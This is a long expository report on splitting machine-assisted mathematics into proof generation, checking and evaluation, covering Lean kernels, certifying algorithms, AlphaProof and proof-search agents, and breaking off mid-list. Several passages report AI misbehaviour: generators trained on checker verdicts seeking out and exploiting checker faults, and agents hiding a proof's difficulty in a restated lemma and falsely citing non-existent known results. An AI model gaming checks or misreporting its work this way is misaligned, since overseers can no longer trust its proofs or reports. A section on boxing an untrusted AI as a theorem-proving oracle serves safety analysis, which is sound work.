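# Separating proof generation, proof checking and proof evaluation in machine-assisted mathematics

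## The three jobs: finding a proof, checking it, and judging what it shows

In machine-assisted mathematics, computer programs do part of the work of proving theorems. That work consists of three jobs. A person or program has to find an argument for a statement. Each step of the argument then has to be checked. Finally, someone has to judge whether the proved statement is the one people cared about and what the result is worth. A mathematician working with pencil and paper does all three jobs more or less at once. Computers separate them, because a program can be very good at finding proofs and still produce many wrong ones, and another program can check steps almost infallibly without any information about what the theorem is for.

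Programs that check proofs go back to the late 1960s. The recent change is in how proofs are found. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and a week later Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, called AI "remarkably good at proving theorems", both in ordinary mathematical prose and in formal languages. Around 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean. According to the post, some people take the papers with Lean code to be definitely correct. Others conclude that the code is little evidence of correctness, because Lean's own checking program has had a fault and AI models exploit faults. The post puts the truth somewhere between these views,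 and working out where requires being clear about what "checked" covers.

### What goes in and what comes out

The *generator* is whatever produces a candidate proof. It may be a person, a search program or an AI model, and it works from a statement and the available definitions and earlier theorems. It can fail by finding nothing, or by producing an argument with a gap or a false step. Neither failure leads people to accept a false theorem as long as a reliable check follows, so nobody has to trust the generator or know how it works.

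The *checker* is a program that takes a formal statement and a candidate proof, applies fixed logical rules to each step, and accepts or rejects the proof. If it rejects a good proof, the generator can rewrite the proof and try again. Accepting a bad proof is much more serious, because a false statement may be added to the theorems that later proofs rely on. The error can then spread, since the usual rules of logic allow every statement to be derived from a single contradiction.

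The third job belongs to the *evaluator*, the person or system that judges what an accepted proof establishes. The evaluator needs the formal statement, the definitions and assumptions it rests on, and the informal claim it is supposed to express. The output is a judgement in ordinary language, for instance that the formal statement is the theorem the paper announces, and that the theorem is new. An evaluator goes wrong by reading more into a statement than it contains, or by overlooking something valuable because it looks technical.

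*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) divides the work slightly differently. It assigns a machine to check whether the derivation is valid, an expert to judge whether the formal statement means what the informal question meant, and a community to judge whether the result is significant. In this report, the evaluator judges both meaning and significance, since both concern the content of a theorem and a valid derivation settles neither. The two judgments can still differ, because a faithful statement may be of no interest to anyone.

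### The vocabulary of formal proof

An ordinary proof in a journal leaves out most of its steps, and the reader has to supply them. A *formal proof* includes every step, written in a precise language in which each step is an instance of a stated rule. The steps trace back to *axioms*, statements that the system accepts without proof. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), Hales counts a proof as formal only once someone has verified it down to the primitive rules and the axioms. Separating the jobs is easier if a formal proof is instead defined as a kind of text, which may turn out to be right or wrong when a checker runs on it.

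The steps are very small. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, 2026) gives the example of n + 0 = n and 0 + n = n, which most people would regard as the same fact. With the usual formal definition of addition, n + 0 = n holds by definition, but 0 + n = n needs a proof by induction, which shows that the equation holds for 0 and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

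Nobody could write long arguments at this level of detail unaided, so mathematicians use software called a *proof assistant*. The user writes a fairly high-level description of a proof, and the software fills in the detail and checks it. Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians have adopted most widely; others include Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. Each comes with a *library*, a collection of definitions and proved theorems that later work can cite instead of starting from the axioms. Lean's main library, Mathlib, uses only three axioms.

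A small part of the proof assistant, the *kernel*, makes the final check of a proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes Lean's kernel as a program with only the machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logical language and check them. Almost all of mathematics lies outside it. The real numbers, for example, are in the library, and the kernel treats a theorem about them like any other piece of formal text. Coretto remarks that a library therefore needs no trust of its own, since every item in it carries a proof that the kernel has verified. This is true of theorems, but a definition has nothing to prove, so the kernel cannot detect that "prime" has been defined badly.

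A generator outputs a *certificate*, a complete record of the proof that a checker can verify without repeating the search that led to it. In Lean, the certificate is a *proof term*. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) describes this term as a single program that Lean builds from the commands the user typed. The kernel checks the term, not the commands or any false starts that preceded them.

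### Why checking ends and searching may not

Aryal offers a theorem small enough to check by hand: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The proof first applies a library lemma, which states that if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z, to get a ≤ c. It then applies another lemma, which states that if x ≤ z, then x ≤ z + 1, to get a ≤ c + 1.

To check the first step, a program must confirm that the right-hand side of one assumption is the same as the left-hand side of the other. Both are b. If the generator had supplied the assumptions in the wrong order, the program would have found an a where the lemma requires a c and rejected the proof. The program doesn't need to understand numbers or their order, because it only compares text with patterns, one step at a time, until no steps remain. Since a formal proof has finitely many steps and each comparison takes a finite amount of time, the check always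 ends with a yes or a no.

Checking a step in Lean may require a calculation, such as working out that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number, and some contrived inputs make the calculation run forever. In practice, checkers therefore limit time and memory, and they don't accept a proof that exceeds those limits. This can be inconvenient, but it doesn't change what it means for a proof to be accepted.

Searching for a proof has no such guarantee. One crude method is to write out all possible texts in order of length and run the checker on each. This eventually finds a proof if the statement has one, but otherwise it runs for ever, and an onlooker can never tell whether the search is hopeless or just slow. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no program can take an arbitrary statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "for every" and "there is")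 and always answer correctly, after finitely many steps, whether it has a proof.

Turing's argument, in its usual modern form, begins by supposing that some program H could determine, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually stops on that input. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text, and runs forever if it does but stops if it doesn't. When D is run on its own text, it stops exactly if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. For any program and input, one can also write down a logical formula that has a proof exactly when the program stops on that input. A method for deciding whether any given formula has a proof would therefore give us H, so no such method can exist either.

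The same goes for provability from the axioms of arithmetic and from the much stronger axioms behind Lean, provided that they are consistent. No single program can decide whether every statement is provable, but this doesn't put any particular conjecture out of reach. Programs can decide every case in some restricted families of statements, such as those about whole numbers that use addition but no multiplication.

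In practice, trying every possible text fails long before undecidability matters, because there are too many texts. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10^170 texts of 100 characters, and serious formal proofs are far longer than that. A good generator looks in promising places, and it can guess because each guess is easy to test. Coretto describes current practice this way: an AI model proposes more candidate derivations than any person could write out, the kernel rejects the ones that fail, and the model uses the error messages to guide its next attempt.

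### One example through all three jobs

Before anyone can formally prove that there are infinitely many primes, someone has to decide how to state it. *Infinitude of Primes* (2024), the opening of a series of worked Lean proofs, begins with "the set of primes is infinite" and observes that this need not be the form that is easiest to prove or most useful later. A common choice, which Mathlib also offers, is that for every number n there is a prime at least as large as n. Mathematicians switch between such versions without thinking, but in Lean each switch needs a proof.

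Here is that statement in Lean's notation, and under it a version with one wrong symbol:

```
intended:  ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p ≥ n ∧ Nat.Prime p
slip:      ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p ≥ n → Nat.Prime p
```

The sign ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and ℕ is the set of natural numbers, beginning with 0. The intended statement and the slip sound much alike when read quickly. The intended statement uses ∧, "and", so it means that for every n there is a p such that p ≥ n and p is prime. The slip uses →, "if … then", so it means that for every n there is a p such that *if* p ≥ n, *then* p is prime.

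To prove the intended statement, a generator needs an idea such as Euclid's. Let p be a prime that divides n! + 1. If p were at most n, it would also divide n!, and hence 1, which no prime does. So p is larger than n.

A generator can prove the statement containing the slip without any mathematical idea. For n = 0 it takes p = 2, which makes the "if … then" statement true because 2 is prime. For any n greater than 0 it takes p = 0. The condition p ≥ n is then false, and in logic an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true, so it doesn't matter that 0 is not prime. These two cases cover every n, which completes the proof.

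The checker correctly accepts this proof, because the statement as given is true and each step of the argument is valid. More checkers would accept it too. The generator also worked correctly, since it proved exactly what someone asked it to prove.

An evaluator who works out what the slip means will find that it is equivalent to the claim that at least one prime exists, so it would be true even if 2 were the only prime. For n greater than 0, the statement is trivially true because p = 0 always satisfies it. For n = 0, the condition p ≥ 0 holds for every p, so the statement reduces to "there is a prime".

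A machine would not expose the slip by formally proving that the suspect statement is equivalent to "the set of primes is infinite". Both statements are true, any two true statements are equivalent in the logician's sense, and a capable generator could prove the equivalence by proving Euclid's theorem along the way. A better test replaces the primes with an arbitrary set. *Different Proofs* derives the equivalence of the two correct versions from the general fact that a set of natural numbers is infinite exactly if, for every number, some member of the set exceeds it. The corresponding general claim for the slip is false, because it fails for the set whose only member is 2. A checker can confirm all this once somebody has thought to ask, but choosing the test and recognising that the general version is the one that matters are already part of evaluation.

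The evaluator also has to know which differences to ignore. *Different Proofs* states the theorem for a prime greater than n, while the statement above is for one at least as large as n. This difference doesn't matter, because applying the weaker version to n + 1 gives a prime greater than n.

Coretto's general point is that the kernel certifies a conditional claim, that the conclusion follows from the stated hypotheses by way of the library and the axioms. The kernel does not examine the hypotheses themselves, so it would accept a proof of "if there are infinitely many primes, then there are infinitely many primes" as readily as it accepts Euclid's. Coretto also cites three independent formalization projects that report formal statements that had drifted from the intended claims, so the problem also occurs outside textbook examples. The evaluator's reading is feasible because there is little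 to read. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, and in the primes example the evaluator needs to read only one line.

### Who does the jobs today

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about the distribution of primes. He had found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running the proof through Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel, and separately explains why the formal theorems correctly express the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also lists the correctness of the statement and the validity of the proof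 as separate criteria, and relies on experts in Lean and number theory to vet the statement.

People do not always do the evaluation. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs. Kallel and El Louadi found that the project's own records listed the results as "agent-reviewed", which they take to mean that no human expert in the field had checked the statements.

| Job | Who does it today | What a favourable verdict covers | What it does not cover |
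|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof (generator) | People, search programs, AI models, often in combination | A candidate proof exists | Whether any step of the candidate is valid |
| Checking it (checker) | The kernel of a proof assistant, sometimes with independently written kernels beside it | The formal statement follows from its hypotheses and the axioms, provided that the checker works correctly | Whether the statement expresses the intended claim; whether the hypotheses are reasonable; whether the result matters |
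| Judging what it shows (evaluator) | Mathematicians who can read the formal language; in some releases, AI models | The statement says what the informal claim says, and the result has a certain worth | Whether the steps are valid, which the evaluator takes from the checker |

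## Why the system that finds a proof should not be the one that certifies it

Four claims support having a separate checker certify a proof, even when the AI model that wrote it could also check it. Checking a proof is easier than finding one. A checker can be simple enough for people to inspect, unlike a powerful generator. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what produced it. And a generator that checks its own proof tends to repeat its mistakes. Each claim is broadly right but needs a qualification.

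### Checking costs less than finding

*Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) illustrates how much less work checking can take than searching. A sorting network is a fixed list of compare-and-swap steps that puts any input of a given length in order, and the aim was to prove that no shorter list would work. A search program built up partial networks and dropped one whenever it found a relabelling of the positions that showed another to be at least as good. The program logged about 70 million of these comparisons in a 27-gigabyte file. A checker that reads the log can confirm each relabelling without having to search for it, which makes it faster by several orders of magnitude. The log does not have to be trusted, because the checker rejects any entry that is wrong.

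It is partly an open question whether finding a proof is always harder than checking one. For proofs of unlimited length, the undecidability result settles it, because checking always ends and searching may not. If one asks only for proofs of up to a million symbols, the search is finite too, and a clever method might avoid trying an astronomical number of texts. Whether such a method exists is a form of the P versus NP problem, which Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* describes as asking whether solutions that are easy to check are also easy to find. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it. Even if the answer were yes, there would still be reason to separate the two tasks, because the checker would be the simpler program and so easier to trust.

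A post on the blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) also raises a practical objection, which is that users of Coq (now Rocq) don't exchange finished certificates. They download each other's source files and run them again, and the software that processes those files may itself search and may never stop. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) gives a partial answer. Once the proof tool has processed such a file, it can write out the complete derivation, which a simple checker can go through without searching. Complete derivations are larger, though, and leaving parts out to make the certificate smaller gives the checker more to reconstruct. So checking is reliably easy when the certificate is complete, and less so the closer the certificate is to a source file.

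### Reading the checker instead of the proof

Pollack holds that people come to believe a proof through a personal experience of understanding it. A large formal proof is too long for anyone to have that experience. He suggests that the reader instead understand the checking program, and believe the proof because that program accepted it. This is feasible if the program is short. The kernel of HOL Light has fewer than 500 lines, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, few enough for people to check by hand. Nobody can check the billions of numerical parameters in a large AI model that way.

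The benefit here comes from the checker's small size, and a separate checker can still be large. Pollack repeats a remark by J Moore, a co-creator of the older proof system NQTHM. Moore said that for years, anyone who wanted to believe everything NQTHM had checked would have done better to read all the proofs than the program, because the program was longer. That changed only when Natarajan Shankar used NQTHM to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

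Even a short checker needs to be checked. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* proves the relevant theory in Coq and extracts the checker from that proof, so the remaining trust is in Coq. Pollack also considers the hardware. Running the same checker on different machines makes it very unlikely that a faulty processor or compiler caused an acceptance, but a bug in the checker itself would be present on every machine. A proof that the whole computer system works correctly would be another formal proof in need of a trusted checker, and the system would still depend on a physical device whose behaviour is a matter for physics. Pollack concludes that machine checking can give more confidence than ordinary refereeing, but that no method can give certainty.

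### Who wrote the proof

A proof in ordinary prose leaves out many steps, so a referee reasonably relies partly on signs that the author is competent. AI models have made those signs less useful. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, whereas AI-written arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. A formal proof makes such signs unnecessary. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes a formally verified proof as one whose correctness no longer depends on the author's reputation or diligence.

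This holds only if the recipient has the proof and runs the checker. Pollack rejects a proposal to attach a cryptographic signature showing that some tool has already checked a theorem, because a checker should accept a theorem only by checking a proof of it. He also discusses evidence that depends on random choices. Someone who tosses the coins in a probabilistic test may be convinced by the outcome, but a written record of another person's tosses may be fake, so it matters who produced the record.

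A generator can still use the checker's error messages while it works, as current AI models do. The recipient then runs the check again, and only that run counts as the verdict.

### What a second grader adds

The fourth claim matters most where no formal proof exists and a fallible grader, such as an AI model that reads proofs in prose, judges the proof. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 10 are correct. A grader accepts 95% of correct proofs and 2% of wrong ones. On average, it accepts 9.5 of the 10 correct proofs and 19.8 of the 990 wrong ones. Only 9.5 of the 29.3 accepted proofs, or 32%, are correct, even though the grader is right about 98% of the time.

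The trouble is that wrong candidates are so common. If 500 of the 1,000 candidates were correct, the same grader would accept 475 correct proofs and 10 wrong ones, and 98% of the accepted proofs would be correct. A grader can thus do very well on a test set that is half correct and be of little use on open problems, where almost every attempt fails. In general,

odds that an accepted proof is correct = (correct candidates ÷ wrong candidates) × (acceptance rate for correct proofs ÷ acceptance rate for wrong proofs).

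If a generator produces ten times as many wrong candidates for each correct one, the grader must accept wrong proofs at a tenth of the previous rate to keep the same odds that an accepted proof is correct. This fits Tao's remark, reported in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, that the amount of automation one can profitably use is roughly proportionate to how stringent the verification is.

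If another grader with the same rates must also accept each proof, and the two graders' errors are independent, the new grader accepts 95% of the 9.5 correct proofs and 2% of the 19.8 wrong ones. That leaves 9.0 correct proofs and 0.4 wrong ones, so about 96% of the accepted proofs are correct. If the two graders make exactly the same errors, the new one accepts all 29.3 proofs and adds nothing.

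Real graders fall in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, and found that the ten supplied about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for averaging n equally correlated measurements gives the same figure: n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5. If two graders each accept a wrong proof with probability p, both accept it with probability p² + correlation × p(1 − p). With p = 0.02 and a correlation of 0.21, this is about 0.0045, about eleven times the probability for independent graders. The table applies the same correlation to correct proofs.

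| Who has to accept the proof | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Two graders with independent errors | 9.0 | 0.4 | 96% |
| Two graders with error correlation 0.21 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 67% |
| Two graders with identical errors | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |

Even a modest correlation therefore removes much of the benefit. The 0.21 is only an illustration, since the correlation between graders of mathematical proofs could be higher or lower.

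A generator that grades its own proofs is probably closer to the bottom row than two different models would be. If it wrote a false step using an incorrect version of a theorem, it will use the same incorrect version when it checks the step. Self-checking can still catch slips, such as a lost minus sign, but it is weakest against misconceptions, which are also the errors most likely to produce a coherent and persuasive argument.

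Switching to another AI model as the grader helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and for more accurate models, so the best available second grader may share more errors than a mediocre one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. Its data could not separate the possible causes, which include shared training and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the right answers.

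Unlike all of these, a proof checker does not judge whether an argument is plausible, so it cannot reproduce a generator's misconception about a theorem. If a checker never accepts a wrong proof, every proof it accepts is correct, even if it rejects half of the correct ones.

### When the generator looks for faults

When developers train a generator by rewarding accepted proofs, a wrong proof that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, and training strengthens whatever led to that reward. The calculation so far is a poor model of such a generator because it assumes that the checker misses wrong proofs only by chance. Tao told Live Science that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal". In his essay, he explains that generative AI optimises for output that appears satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at finding where a measure differs from what it is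 supposed to measure.

Suppose a checker has a fault that a wrong proof triggers by chance once in a million times. If 990 of 1,000 candidate proofs are wrong, the chance of even one false acceptance is about 0.1%, so an ordinary test would almost certainly find no errors. Now let a generator make a million varied attempts. The chance that at least one triggers the fault is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and a generator that learns from the checker's responses may need far fewer attempts. Once it has found the fault, it can trigger it deliberately. If the trick works for any statement, all 990 wrong proofs can pass and only 1% of the accepted proofs are correct, even though the checker and its measured error rate have not changed.

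A checker's average error rate is therefore a poor measure of its safety against a generator that searches. It matters more whether the checker would accept any wrong proof, and how hard such a proof is to find. Many such proofs exist for AI graders, while a proof kernel is supposed to accept none, although some kernels, including Lean's, have had faults. A second checker helps against accidental errors because two rare errors seldom coincide, but it helps against a searching generator only if no wrong proof passes both checkers, or if such a proof is very hard to find.

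### Where the division comes from

Pollack's 1998 paper is the clearest early statement of the split between checking and evaluation. He imagines receiving computer files with the claim that they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem. He divides the problem of believing this claim into two questions.

The question "Is it a theorem?" is about whether the files contain a derivation in the stated formal system, which a machine can check because the question is formal. The question "What theorem is it?" is about whether the derived formula means what the sender claims. Pollack holds that no machine can answer this second question, because the claimed meaning is informal. A reader has to answer it. The reader can skip most of the proof but has to trust the software that displays the formula, its assumptions and its definitions, since even a perfect check of the proof would not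 help if the software displayed the wrong formula.

Pollack was answering a 1979 argument by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They held that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, discussing and reusing it, and that machine-checked proofs cannot go through this process. Pollack agrees that trust comes from a social process, but thinks machine-checked proofs can go through one too, because many people can recheck the same file with checkers they have examined themselves. He credits John Slaney with a similar proposal from 1994, to "verify the proofs rather than the programs which produce them".

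Computer scientists were meanwhile developing the same idea for calculations in general. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a *certifying algorithm* as one that takes an input x and returns an output y and a witness w, which is evidence that y is right for x. A separate checker examines x, y and w.

Their introductory example concerns graphs, which are points joined by lines. A graph is bipartite if each point can be coloured red or green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers yes or no, and the user has to trust the answer. A certifying program returns a suitable colouring with a yes, and the checker checks that the ends of each line have different colours. With a no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines. The colours would have to alternate around the loop, so after an odd number of steps the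 starting point would need both colours, which is impossible.

The user has to understand why such a loop rules out a colouring, but does not have to know that every non-bipartite graph contains one. The programmer relies on that fact to be sure that the program always has something to return. McConnell and colleagues, who know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, stress that a simple checker is not enough, because the user must also see why the witness proves the answer. Oertel's thesis on combinatorial optimization shows that one can add certificates to a solver without changing its internal reasoning, and pairs such solvers with a formally verified checker.

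Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989) deals mainly with programs that return an answer without a certificate, so its checkers test a program by running it on further inputs. Suppose a program decides whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points, and it outputs "different" for G and H. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the names of the chosen graph's points, and runs the program on the result and G. If G and H really are different, a correct program outputs "same" exactly when the checker chose G. If they are the same, the shuffled graph doesn't reveal which one the checker chose, so the program fails this test with probability 1/2. A false "different" therefore survives 20 rounds with a probability below one in a million. The checker must toss the coins itself, for the reason Pollack gives.

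The division into generator, checker and evaluator seems to have no single origin. Pollack poses two questions and treats the tools that construct a proof as something the reader can ignore. Kallel and El Louadi leave generation out of their three-part division and say that practitioners have always known the distinction. They trace the gap between a formal object and what it represents to an argument about computer programs that James Fetzer published in 1988. Tao lists five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having the community accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. The last three fall to the evaluator. The practice of checking a result without repeating the work is far older, and McConnell and colleagues find it in al-Khwarizmi's partial test for multiplication.

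### An untrusted AI that may only prove theorems

In AI safety, the same division has been proposed as a way to get useful work from a system that might be hostile. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others describe it in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways a much more intelligent system could do harm through its answers. Alice proposes sealing it in a chamber on the Moon, then limiting its output to a few bits. Bob replies that even a few bits of advice could steer people towards a disaster.

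Alice's last design has the AI prove theorems that people chose beforehand, using Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms of mathematics. A verifier reads each proof, outputs 0 or 1, and is then destroyed. Nobody sees the proof, so the AI can't use it to persuade or mislead anyone. The AI can get a 1 for an unprovable statement only if the verifier is faulty. Bob agrees that this design might work but objects that it makes the system useless.

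He means that the oracle is useless for protecting the world from other dangerous AI systems. Bob doesn't dispute Alice's claim that it could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years, but he objects that AI alignment researchers rarely have an exact statement that only needs a proof. Most of their work is thinking of the statement, so an oracle would have put his own field perhaps a week or a month ahead. If the AI may suggest statements as well, it regains a rich channel for influencing what people build. The notes after the dialogue make the more general point that once a restricted AI is really safe, it often has no obvious use, and that trying to describe a concrete use tends to reveal the problem.

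A result from August 2026 partly supports the point about choosing statements. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recounts that someone at Anthropic asked a version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model did not prove it, but did prove that more than 66% of the zeros in question lie where the hypothesis puts all of them, up from about 42%. Mathematicians then read and condensed the argument. An oracle given only the hypothesis would have returned 0, and its users would have learned nothing about the 66%. They would also have had no argument to read, which two of Tao's stages, explanation and acceptance, require.

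In one comment on Arbital, a reader calls the oracle equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. In another, a reader asks whether hiding the solution makes much difference. If the AI always does its best, users can recover a solution one digit at a time by asking whether there is one that starts with 1, and so on. If the AI sometimes declines to answer, it can still cause trouble. With 100 provable theorems in the queue, for example, an AI that decides which ones to prove controls 100 bits of output, even though each 1 correctly reports that a theorem is provable.

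## How proofs are generated, and what a generator must hand over

Generators range from a person who types every step to teams of AI agents that write more than anyone could read. The less people can follow how a generator works, the more they must rely on what it hands over. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, not for an object that a program could test directly. But a program can check the proof itself if it is written in a formal language.

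### A person writing tactics

People who prove theorems in Lean mostly write *tactics*, commands that build a proof step by step. Lean displays the *goal*, the statement that still needs a proof, and each tactic either closes the goal or replaces it with others that should be easier. This is a tactic proof of the small theorem from earlier, that a ≤ b and b ≤ c together give a ≤ c + 1:

```
theorem small (a b c : ℕ) (h₁ : a ≤ b) (h₂ : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c + 1 := by
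  apply Nat.le_succ_of_le   -- the goal is now a ≤ c
  apply Nat.le_trans h₁     -- the goal is now b ≤ c
  exact h₂                  -- no goals remain
```

The proof uses the same two lemmas as before but works backwards from the conclusion to the two assumptions, h₁ and h₂. Lean builds the proof term `Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans h₁ h₂)` from these lines, and the kernel checks that term.

Some tactics do much more than apply one lemma. The tactic `omega` handles many statements about whole numbers, addition and inequalities, and it proves this theorem in one line. Most users don't know how it finds its proofs, and it could contain bugs. But `omega` has to produce a term too, and if a bug makes the term wrong, the kernel rejects it and the user sees an error message.

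The tactic `sorry` closes any goal without proving it. Lean accepts the file provisionally and records that the theorem depends on an extra axiom, `sorryAx`. This lets users write the outline of a long proof first. *Feedback Loops Guide AI to Proof Checking*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how volunteers worked this way on a proof by Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen. Johan Commelin, a project member, would wake up to find that others had filled in gaps overnight. Today's AI systems use `sorry` in the same way.

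### Sledgehammer: borrowing a proof without believing it

Isabelle users can hand a goal to a tool called Sledgehammer. It selects several hundred library facts that look relevant, translates them and the goal into a simpler logic, and sends the result to several automated provers, such as E, Vampire and Z3. These are separate programs that search for a proof on their own.

If an external prover succeeds, Sledgehammer looks up which facts its proof used, often only a handful, and runs a small prover inside Isabelle on those facts alone. This second search is much easier, and Isabelle's kernel checks every step. The user gets a line such as `by (metis fact_1 fact_2)` to paste into the proof. Nobody needs to audit the selection of facts, the translation or the external provers. If the translation loses information and an external prover returns a proof of something false, the prover inside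 Isabelle fails to rebuild it, and the user loses only a little time.

Researchers at Cambridge and Edinburgh combined provers of this kind with a language model in Draft, Sketch, and Prove. The model drafts an outline, an automated prover fills the gaps, and a formal engine checks the result. Wenda Li of the University of Edinburgh told Communications of the ACM that some gaps are too large for the prover, but that the model produces drafts easily enough to sample millions of them. In a later version, the language model GPT-4o filled in missing details, which raised the number of verified problems in one test set from 85 to 93.

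### AlphaProof: training on the checker's verdict

The verdict on one goal has little effect on how Sledgehammer searches for the next, but Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which its developers described in *Nature* in November 2025, learns from every verdict. Its training needed far more formal problems than people had written, so the developers used a language model to translate problems written in natural language into millions of Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but they were still usable for training because a mistranslated problem is still a definite formal statement that the system can try to prove or refute.

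AlphaProof's neural network reads the current goal, suggests tactics, and estimates how far the goal is from a finished proof. A tree search runs each suggested tactic in Lean, which returns either an error or the new goals, and the search mostly explores branches with good estimates. If a tactic splits a goal into several, the search has to close all of them. When no goals remain, the network trains on the successful tactics and becomes more likely to suggest similar ones.

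For very hard problems, AlphaProof generates many variants of the problem, trains on them for days, and then returns to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. It outputs an ordinary tactic proof. Nobody can audit the network that chose the tactics, but this isn't necessary because Lean can check the proof itself.

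### Agents that search for proofs of open problems

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger Google DeepMind system that uses AlphaProof as a tool. The user supplies a Lean file with the target theorem and `sorry` in place of its proof, and marks the parts that the agent may edit. At the end, a validator checks that the proof compiles and that the agent has not tampered with the statement.

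The basic version runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, and the copies don't communicate with each other. Each copy reasons in prose, edits the file, compiles it, and uses Lean's error message to guide the next edit. If a `sorry` is left when the session ends, the model adds a comment on what it learned, and the next session starts from that file.

The full version can also send a gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. A disproof is useful because it shows the model that its plan relies on a false lemma. The copies also share a pool of unfinished proofs. The checker gives too little guidance here, because it rejects a proof with one gap just as it rejects a proof with ten. A cheaper model therefore compares the unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and its comparisons are converted into Elo ratings like those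 of chess players. The ratings can be wrong, but they only decide what the agents work on next, so a bad rating wastes computing time but cannot get a false theorem accepted.

The team ran the full version on 353 formalized problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine (2.5%) for a few hundred dollars each, including two that had been open for 56 years. The nine formal statements belong to seven numbered problems, and one of them generalises a question Erdős posed. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

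The researchers later tried the basic version on the nine problems the full version had solved. It also solved all nine, but cost more on the harder ones. This suggests that specialised search adds less as general models improve. The comparison is one-sided, however, because it leaves out the 344 problems the full version failed to solve. *OEIS Open* (2026) has since run simpler agents on the OEIS conjectures, usually with a limit of $50 per conjecture.

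Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at a sample of failures. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, and left that lemma as `sorry`. Telling it not to do this didn't help. In other cases it left a gap and claimed that the missing lemma was a known result from the literature, but the researchers found that no such result existed. A tired referee might have missed either problem in a prose proof, but in Lean the gap is still marked `sorry`, whatever the agent claims in a comment.

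### Hamilton's theorem: why a worker's report is not enough

Other agent systems turn an existing prose proof, which may itself come from an AI model, into a formal one. *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalized seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. The main result of one paper came from an AI agent that writes proofs in ordinary language. LeanMarathon received the statements in a separate file, so it did not choose what to prove.

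*A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (Chow, Liao and Qin, 2026) gives an unusually full account of such a system. Richard Hamilton's 1982 theorem is about three-dimensional spaces that are finite in extent and have no edge. If such a space has a geometry with positive Ricci curvature, a kind of average curvature, it also has one with the same positive curvature everywhere and in every direction. The release contains 1,945,081 lines of Lean, about 57,000 of them taken from another project.

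The agents work in three tiers:

- The *leader* keeps the main theorem, the overall route of the proof, and the decisions that the human authors have to review. It gets summaries of the mathematics, not logs of proof attempts.
- The *orchestrator* keeps track of which lemmas are still open, checks returned work and saves the state of the project to disk.
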